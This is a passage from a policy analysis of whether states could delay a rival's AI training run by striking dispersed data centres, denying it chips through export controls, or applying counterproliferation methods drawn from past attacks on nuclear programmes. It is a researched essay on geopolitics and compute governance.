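Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, and the training sites are connected by a link that carries 1 terabit (a trillion bits) a second. The weights amount to 16 trillion bits, so sending them once takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, the exchange lengthens each step to 26 seconds and a 100-day run to 260 days. If the sites exchange weights only every 500 steps, they train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 16, which adds 0.3 per cent, or about eight hours, to a 100-day run.

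The saving reduces quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares the model's error to height in a landscape, and training to a search for low ground. If two copies descend into neighbouring valleys, their average may end up on the hill between them. The developer has to make up for this with extra training.

### From the 2023 method to the runs of 2026

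Start-ups were the first to use these methods for sizeable models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on machines linked by the internet. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for seven. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a version that sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids most of the waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total reduction in communication at about a hundredfold when developers also send the numbers in a shorter format.

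The table lists the main runs and tests for which sizes are public.

| Run or test | Developer | Weights | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | linked by the internet |
| INTELLECT-2 (reinforcement learning) | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | over 800 nodes linked by the internet |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | linked by the internet |
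| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72.7 billion | linked by the internet |
| Long-distance test | Nvidia | 340 billion | two data centres 1,000 km apart |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Google | up to 9 billion | eight semi-independent groups of chips |

Covenant-72B, the largest published run with a DiLoCo-type method as of May 2026, used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4 used roughly a thousand times as many. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. It does not expect the internet runs to catch up this decade, because small developers will struggle to gather enough chips.

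A government or a large company already has the chips, so the internet runs probably understate what it could do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger run, drawing ten gigawatts across 23 sites next to American power stations. The sites would be joined by 4,800 kilometres of new optical fibre, with links carrying 6,000 terabits a second, and would synchronise at every step. A step would take about five seconds and the data exchange at most a quarter of a second, so the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run to no more than 105 days. The network would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs.

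The calculation shows that neither distance nor the cost of cable rules out such a run. It mostly leaves aside the engineering problem of making thousands of machines at 23 sites work together for months. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia's test joined only two distant sites. Nobody has published a training run of Grok 4's size across twenty distant sites.

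The newest work lets training continue when some chips fail. The original DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups and adds a program that combines results from whichever groups are ready. If a group breaks down, the others carry on, and the failed group catches up when it returns.

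They tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop failed chips and add them back later did useful work 58 per cent of the time. Training split across eight groups of chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, and sixteen groups raised this to 93 per cent. A model with 5 billion weights trained under these conditions scored about as well on text and image tests as one trained normally without failures.

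The result is impressive, but the simulated failures were unlike an air raid. They struck at random, and the chips came back into service. Missiles would destroy whole sites permanently, and an attacker would aim at whatever the rest of the system depended on most. That might be the machines running the coordinating program, but they use ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so the owner could keep spares in several places.

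### How much efficiency dispersal costs

Estimates of the loss in quality differ. Epoch AI, citing earlier experiments, reports that a developer going from one site to eight with DiLoCo needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much, and a 100-day run would take 180 days on the same chips. But Douillard and colleagues found that models trained in eight groups matched ordinary ones at every size up to 9 billion weights.

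Part of the difference may come from measurement, because similar test scores can hide a small gap in the underlying error. Model size also matters, because larger models seem to suffer less when their copies drift apart, which would help a frontier project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* accounts for this, but its formulas come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and it warns that predictions far beyond that range are uncertain.

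An owner with enough fibre could avoid most of this loss by synchronising its sites at every training step, but the run would then depend on every link all the time. DiLoCo wastes some compute but lets a site work alone for over an hour in the example above, so a cut cable would do little harm if engineers repaired it quickly.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because the machines on which the model attempts tasks can use a version that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, those machines used four times as much compute as the ones updating the weights. A developer could scatter most of such a run and keep the sensitive updating in one protected place. Dispersal therefore becomes easier as the reinforcement learning stage grows.

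### What an attacker gains by destroying some of the sites

If a run continues on the surviving sites, then

new remaining time = old remaining time × number of sites ÷ number of surviving sites

Losing 5 of 20 equal sites therefore makes the rest of the run a third longer. If the attack comes halfway through a 100-day run, the remaining 50 days become about 67, and the run finishes 17 days late. The attacker would have to destroy 10 sites to double the remaining time and 18 to make it ten times as long. The run also loses any work the destroyed sites have done since the last exchange, which is at most 83 minutes' worth in the example.

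To halt the run, the attacker would have to destroy all 20 sites, because each has a full copy of the model. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, and destroys every site it finds. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only 12 per cent. But on average it would destroy 18, and the last 50 days of training would then take 500 days on the remaining two, unless the owner found more chips. Dispersal in this example makes a halt unlikely but leaves the attacker a good chance of causing a long delay.

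Finding the sites is easy if the project is big enough. A gigawatt divided among 20 sites is 50 megawatts each, well above the 10 megawatts at which cooling equipment usually makes a data centre recognisable from above. The owner would need more than 100 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. A run on the scale of Grok 4's would be harder to find. Its 100,000 H100-equivalents, divided among 20 sites, come to 5,000 per site, or about five megawatts, and satellites might well miss several of the sites. Dispersing a run of this size will become more useful as algorithms improve.

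Power shortages may lead companies to spread training runs across several sites even if nobody fears an attack. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses because they are simpler to run, but to connect several sites when no single location can supply enough electricity. Microsoft already plans to link data centres in different regions for large training runs. An attacker could therefore face a distributed project even if its owner didn't distribute it for protection.

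### What the defender pays

The most serious drawback of distributed training is that it makes the weights harder to keep secret. The SL5 design keeps each weight enclave in one building and severely limits what leaves it, while distributed training needs a full copy of the weights in many buildings and regular traffic between them. A spy could then steal the weights from any of twenty sites. A saboteur who got into one site could also send out corrupted updates, which would spread to every copy at the next exchange unless the other sites noticed and rejected them.

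Encryption protects the traffic to some extent. The SL5 draft calls for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether such a link can be safe from the most capable states. If it can't, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. If each training step takes 10 seconds, a daily courier would leave 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in the original DiLoCo experiments. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that daily exchanges might work for reinforcement learning, but they call the idea speculative and warn that distributed training as a whole may be infeasible under their rules.

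A defender could settle for training at one hardened site, sending encrypted checkpoints to a vault elsewhere every day, and keeping a second cluster ready to take over. That would expose far fewer copies and still prevent one air raid from ending the project. But the second cluster would have to be nearly as large and as secure as the first, which few developers could afford.

More sites also require more people. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that procurement, installation and repairs at hundreds of locations need a large workforce, any of whom might talk. Its discussion mainly concerns whistleblowers within reach of an inspecting government, and it rates reward schemes as weak against foreign states. But each new employee is also someone an intelligence service could try to recruit. Suppose one in 2,000 people with access to a site will agree to spy in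 a given year. The chance of at least one spy is then about 10 per cent at a single site with 200 such people, and 86 per cent across 20 sites of the same size.

The owner can reduce the damage by telling each person less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing knowledge into compartments, since a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away an important method. Technicians can replace chips without knowing how the model works, but the engineers who keep twenty sites training together need to know much more, and they will be hard to replace if the owner stops trusting them.

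These precautions delay a project just as damage does. If air gaps, code checks and compartments slow research by 20 per cent, a project that would have taken 12 months takes 15. Spreading a run over 20 sites might add from a few days to most of the run's original length. A state that frightens its rival into these measures may gain several months without a missile strike.

The gain is temporary, because the rival ends up with a project that is harder to watch and stop. An attacker that sees tunnels and new substations under construction also knows its chances will be worse once they are finished, so it may strike before anyone can tell whether the project is dangerous.

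## Could a rival be starved of chips instead?

Tunnels and scattered sites protect the chips a rival already has, but a state that controls part of the chip supply chain can try to keep the rival from getting more, without missile strikes or hacking. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well this works.

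### Who controls each step

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Companies in several countries help make each chip.

| Step | What happens | Leading firms | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
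| Machinery | toolmakers build the lithography machines, which print circuits with light, and other factory equipment | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Fabrication | factories print the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Memory | factories make and stack the HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
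| Packaging | plants join processor and memory | TSMC, specialist contractors | Taiwan and others |

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It does not sell them to China, so Chinese factories use an older type that prints such circuits more slowly and with more defects. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a large scale. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

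### How far the United States can act alone

The United States can bar Nvidia from selling chips to China on its own authority. This is a powerful measure because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips. But Chinese companies also make their own chips, and to prevent that, the United States has to control the supply of foreign chipmaking machines and memory.

The United States can persuade allied governments to restrict their own exporters, but then it is no longer acting alone. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their rules on chipmaking equipment, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The United States can also claim authority over foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, widened that claim in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product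 Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign company that disobeys risks losing American software, parts and customers.

Companies take that risk seriously. In November 2026, BIS made it harder for chip factories to clear Chinese designers' orders on their own authority. TSMC and Samsung then began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

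Allied governments have more reason to resist. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. She also reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Match Act, would give American officials time to negotiate with allies, then direct those officials to impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. Lawmakers softened one provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright from doing so.

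The United States can therefore cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips by itself. To hold back Chinese chip production, it needs foreign companies to obey its rules and their governments to tolerate this.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy loosened and then tightened within a year. In January 2026, BIS began considering applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). For each type of chip, the rule published in the Federal Register (2026) lets a seller ship China at most half as many as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must check every shipment.

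Meanwhile, Chinese companies may have been buying better chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025, the administration announced that it would not enforce an earlier rule on worldwide chip sales. Quartz (2026) reports that the decision may have let companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia obtain Blackwell chips without licences. A year later, BIS issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

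On 16 November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power abroad. Under the terms described in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. ChinaTalk puts that limit at about 760 H100s. If a data centre will not disclose its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows that a licence is required. Suppliers also need licences for almost all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

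The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. Enforcement is uncertain too. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule after critics accused the Commerce Department of delaying action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

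Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither it nor the Match Act had become law by early December.

### How many chips China gets anyway

About 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In April 2026, two analysts separately estimated China's total AI compute for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. One counted chips and rented capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million. The close match may be luck, and the analysts claim accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

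Part of this total is smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. It combines an estimate of how many chips had left legal channels, based on indictments and press investigations, with an estimate of how many were on sale, based on reports on Chinese dealers. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators detect. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

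Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train leading models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

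Rented chips should be easier to police than smuggled ones, because they sit in a few large data centres. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. But the November rule does not yet cover sites inside the United States, and it exempts data centres that only run systems for recommending videos or products. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which could try to claim that exemption for data centres serving TikTok.

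China's domestic chip production adds less to its supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

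These figures come from different dates and methods, so they cannot simply be added together. But the smuggled chips alone would be enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, and the rented chips would be enough for twelve.

### Claims that the controls work, and that they backfire

Anthropic credits the controls with much of the American lead. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argues that closing the loopholes could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and that they collect those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from tighter rules, so its account needs independent support.

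Some of the evidence comes from the companies the rules are meant to hurt. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for its next models (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Lau would like the rule relaxed, but he also had reason to reassure investors, so his admission carries some weight. Policy analysts who favour controls point to Huawei's weakness. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026.

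Critics say the controls push China to replace American technology sooner. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Nvidia would also profit from those sales, and it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, and chip scarcity to the efficient models that Chinese companies have released for anyone to download. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it has an interest in their success. The correlation also cannot show what China would have done without the controls.

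Selling China more chips would probably not have ended its drive for self-sufficiency. China started subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, and its regulators have rejected American chips even when they were available. They barred companies from buying two downgraded Nvidia chips, according to IFP, and reportedly told ByteDance not to use Nvidia chips in new data centres (IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025)). The controls have, however, given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

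That is 60 per cent growth, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. If Huawei's computing output grew only as fast as its revenue, its share of the world's new compute would shrink by more than a third in a year. Both sides can therefore be right. The controls leave China with much less compute this decade, but they may also help create a Chinese industry that no longer needs foreign chips next decade. If that happens, Washington would permanently lose this means of pressure.

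### Why denial is slow

Like the loss of chip factories, a ban on sales leaves installed chips running. A rival can start a run if

chips installed + chips that still arrive ≥ chips the run needs

Export controls reduce only the second term. Suppose China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents and a perfect ban keeps out every new chip. A run with ten times as many chips as Grok 4's would need about a million, so China could start it the day after the ban began. A run that needs 10 million would have to wait. If better algorithms cut the computation required by two-thirds every year, that run would need 3.3 million chips after one year and fit into the existing stock after about 14 months. A developer willing to wait longer for the result could start sooner with fewer chips. In practice, some new chips would get past the ban, which shortens the delay, but China's existing chips are scattered and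 a shortage may slow work on algorithms, both of which lengthen it.

ChinaTalk's model gives a similar result for the November rule. For every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, the growth of China's largest clusters would be a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it about six months behind. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because developers can copy others' methods and learn from others' models.

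Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to work. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an argument by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie that chip controls limit what China can acquire today, while equipment controls limit what it can produce for years to come. Equipment controls come too late for a government that expects a dangerous system within months.

Rented chips are a partial exception, because their owner can cut off a developer in the middle of a run. In early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. But the new rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that fail face restrictions on future exports. A developer could use the 90 days to finish a short run, or copy its checkpoints to China and continue there on fewer or slower chips.

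### Chips that report their location or need a licence

The third bill in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track advanced chips sent abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to locate a chip by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its identity key.

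Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, but the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software.

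Tracking helps investigators find smugglers, but it does not disable the chips. If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, investigators learn only that it is missing. Honest owners may also want to keep chips offline, as the SL5 draft requires for weight enclaves.

Foster plans to propose a stronger measure in 2027, which would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before they run. If each licence lasted 30 days, a government could end a training run within a month by refusing to renew the licences. This would be the only form of denial that reliably works on chips already installed, but it would not affect the millions sold without the check. It would also let Washington shut down foreign buyers' banks, hospitals and research along with their AI projects, and a hacker who broke into the licensing system might be able to do the same. A government that feared an American shutdown would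 have good reason to buy Huawei's chips despite their weaknesses, or to pay smugglers for older Nvidia ones, so the projects Washington most wanted to stop would be the least likely to depend on licensed chips.

### China's minerals

China can retaliate by withholding raw materials. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, and is the largest producer of germanium metal, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In 2025 it added licensing rules for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

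A mineral ban would stop a training run even more slowly than a chip ban. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) explains that gallium goes into power electronics and radio components, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, and most American ones come from Taiwan, which a ban on shipments to the United States would not directly affect. The shortage would delay new data centres only after it reached component makers and they ran down their stocks, and existing data centres would keep running. But the supply would also be slow to replace, since new refineries and mines outside China are probably years from producing much.

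The minerals have been more useful for bargaining. Chinese controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, and SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described renewed Nvidia sales to China as necessary to restart Chinese mineral shipments. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. A year later it said the rule on rented chips broke understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. It still extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences, and a ban on supplying the American military remains, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

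Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. But chip controls take years to have their full effect, and a mineral shortage could persuade the US government to lift them before then.

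## What does the record of attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Nobody has yet attacked a data centre to stop a dangerous AI model, but governments have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks by states on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Using force, sabotage or pressure to keep a country from getting nuclear weapons is called counterproliferation. The best-known attacks were preventive, meaning that the attacker feared a bomb that was still years away.

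A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and chemists can extract it from the used fuel. Making either material requires specialised plants, so attackers have concentrated on those.

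Stopping even a single plant can require several attacks. In the Second World War, the Allies believed Germany's programme depended on heavy water from the Norsk-Hydro works in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to destroy the works in 1942 and failed. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which delayed production by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they had little to lose by trying again.

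### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Israel expected Iraq to make plutonium in it. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel first bombed the reactor's core in the spring of 1979, while it awaited shipment in a French port. The explosion damaged the core, but France and Iraq continued the project. Iranian jets raided the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, and hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

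Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and many American officials came to agree. Whether they were right depends partly on how much the reactor would have produced. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* compiles estimates that differ by a factor of 25. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, a scholar who defends the raid. The last column gives the time needed to collect 5 kilograms, which is enough only for a very sophisticated bomb.

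| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These figures assume that nobody would have intervened, but Reiter thinks France would have. French technicians were always working at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, visited regularly. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive rods weighing up to 20 kilograms in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used extra fuel, which they got from France. Reiter concludes that Iraq was unlikely ever to get a bomb from the reactor Israel destroyed.

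The raid also changed what Iraq wanted. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities and hide the heat they gave off. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

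Tamsett argues that the raid still worked, because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it had not mastered when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by then anyway, because its scientists had not worked out how to design one. He also thinks Tamsett underrates Iraq's progress on enrichment. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

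In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Osirak was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they could use if they later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium.

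Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about whether Iraq already had a bomb programme to speed up. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a scientist whom several people familiar with the programme accuse of exaggeration. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of the scientists, and Fields quotes her as calling the effort before 1981 "both directionless and disorganized". Her account is probably more reliable, though the scientists may have had reasons to play down work that broke a treaty.

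If she is right, the raid delayed a bomb that Iraq had not yet decided to build, and contributed to Iraq's decision to build one. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 led to the programme's end. In the war that followed, the United States bombed numerous nuclear sites, but many of the bombs missed and, as Fuhrmann notes, some sites escaped because the Americans did not know about them. After Iraq's defeat, United Nations inspectors found and dismantled the secret programme. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House adviser, argues that the 1981 raid delayed Iraq just long enough for this to happen. He may be right, but the raid's planners could not have counted on Iraq invading a neighbour nine years later.

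### Syria, 2007

The closest any state has come to halting a rival's nuclear project alone was in September 2007, when Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet operating, and Syria had no other. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. No sign has emerged that it tried again before its civil war began in 2011.

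Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor. President George W. Bush thought his air force could destroy it easily, but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. But few governments condemned Israel's raid. Syria had built the reactor in secret, so it could not easily protest without admitting what it had been doing. The owner of a well-known data centre would not have this reason to keep quiet about an attack.

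### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, before security researchers discovered it in 2010. It broke some of the centrifuges by changing the speed at which they spun, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally acknowledged it. *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists Stuxnet among Israel's covert attempts at sabotage, along with small explosions at Iranian nuclear facilities.

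By the usual estimate, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz, or 11 per cent. American officials told journalists that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

The broken machines alone cannot account for the officials' figure. If Iran had taken a whole year to replace 11 per cent of its centrifuges, it would have lost about six weeks of production. The loss might have been twice that if all the broken machines had been in use, because only around half of those installed were enriching uranium at the time. Most of an 18-month delay would have to come from other effects, such as engineers searching for faults their instruments did not show and managers putting off the plant's expansion. That is possible,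 but nobody outside Iran can measure those effects.

Stuxnet shows that hidden sabotage can reach even a secret, heavily guarded plant, but the damage was temporary. By June 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs, if it chose to make them.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 because it saw Iranian missiles and nuclear facilities as a possible threat to its existence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) calls the operation the most complex and ambitious air offensive in Israel's history. On 22 June the United States joined in, attacking three nuclear facilities.

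Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to inspectors. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the June 2025 attacks affected seven that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor, and left 13 others untouched. The last of the 22 is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen the plant. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had also come under attack, but the agency does not know exactly where it is.

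The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iranian officials said in 2025 that enrichment had stopped because of the damage (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). President Donald Trump said the programme was "obliterated". Early intelligence reports put the delay to the programme at only several months or, at best, a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025).

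CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that how long the delay lasts depends on whether the strikes wrecked the facilities, cut off access to the uranium and damaged the underground sites. Dolzikova, in *Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities*, expects military action alone to set the programme back only incrementally.

Much of the uncertainty concerns uranium that Iran had already enriched. On the day the attacks began, the IAEA put the stockpile at 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*).

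Iran stored uranium of this kind in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), published the day before the next war began, describes satellite images of vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance. Without access, inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

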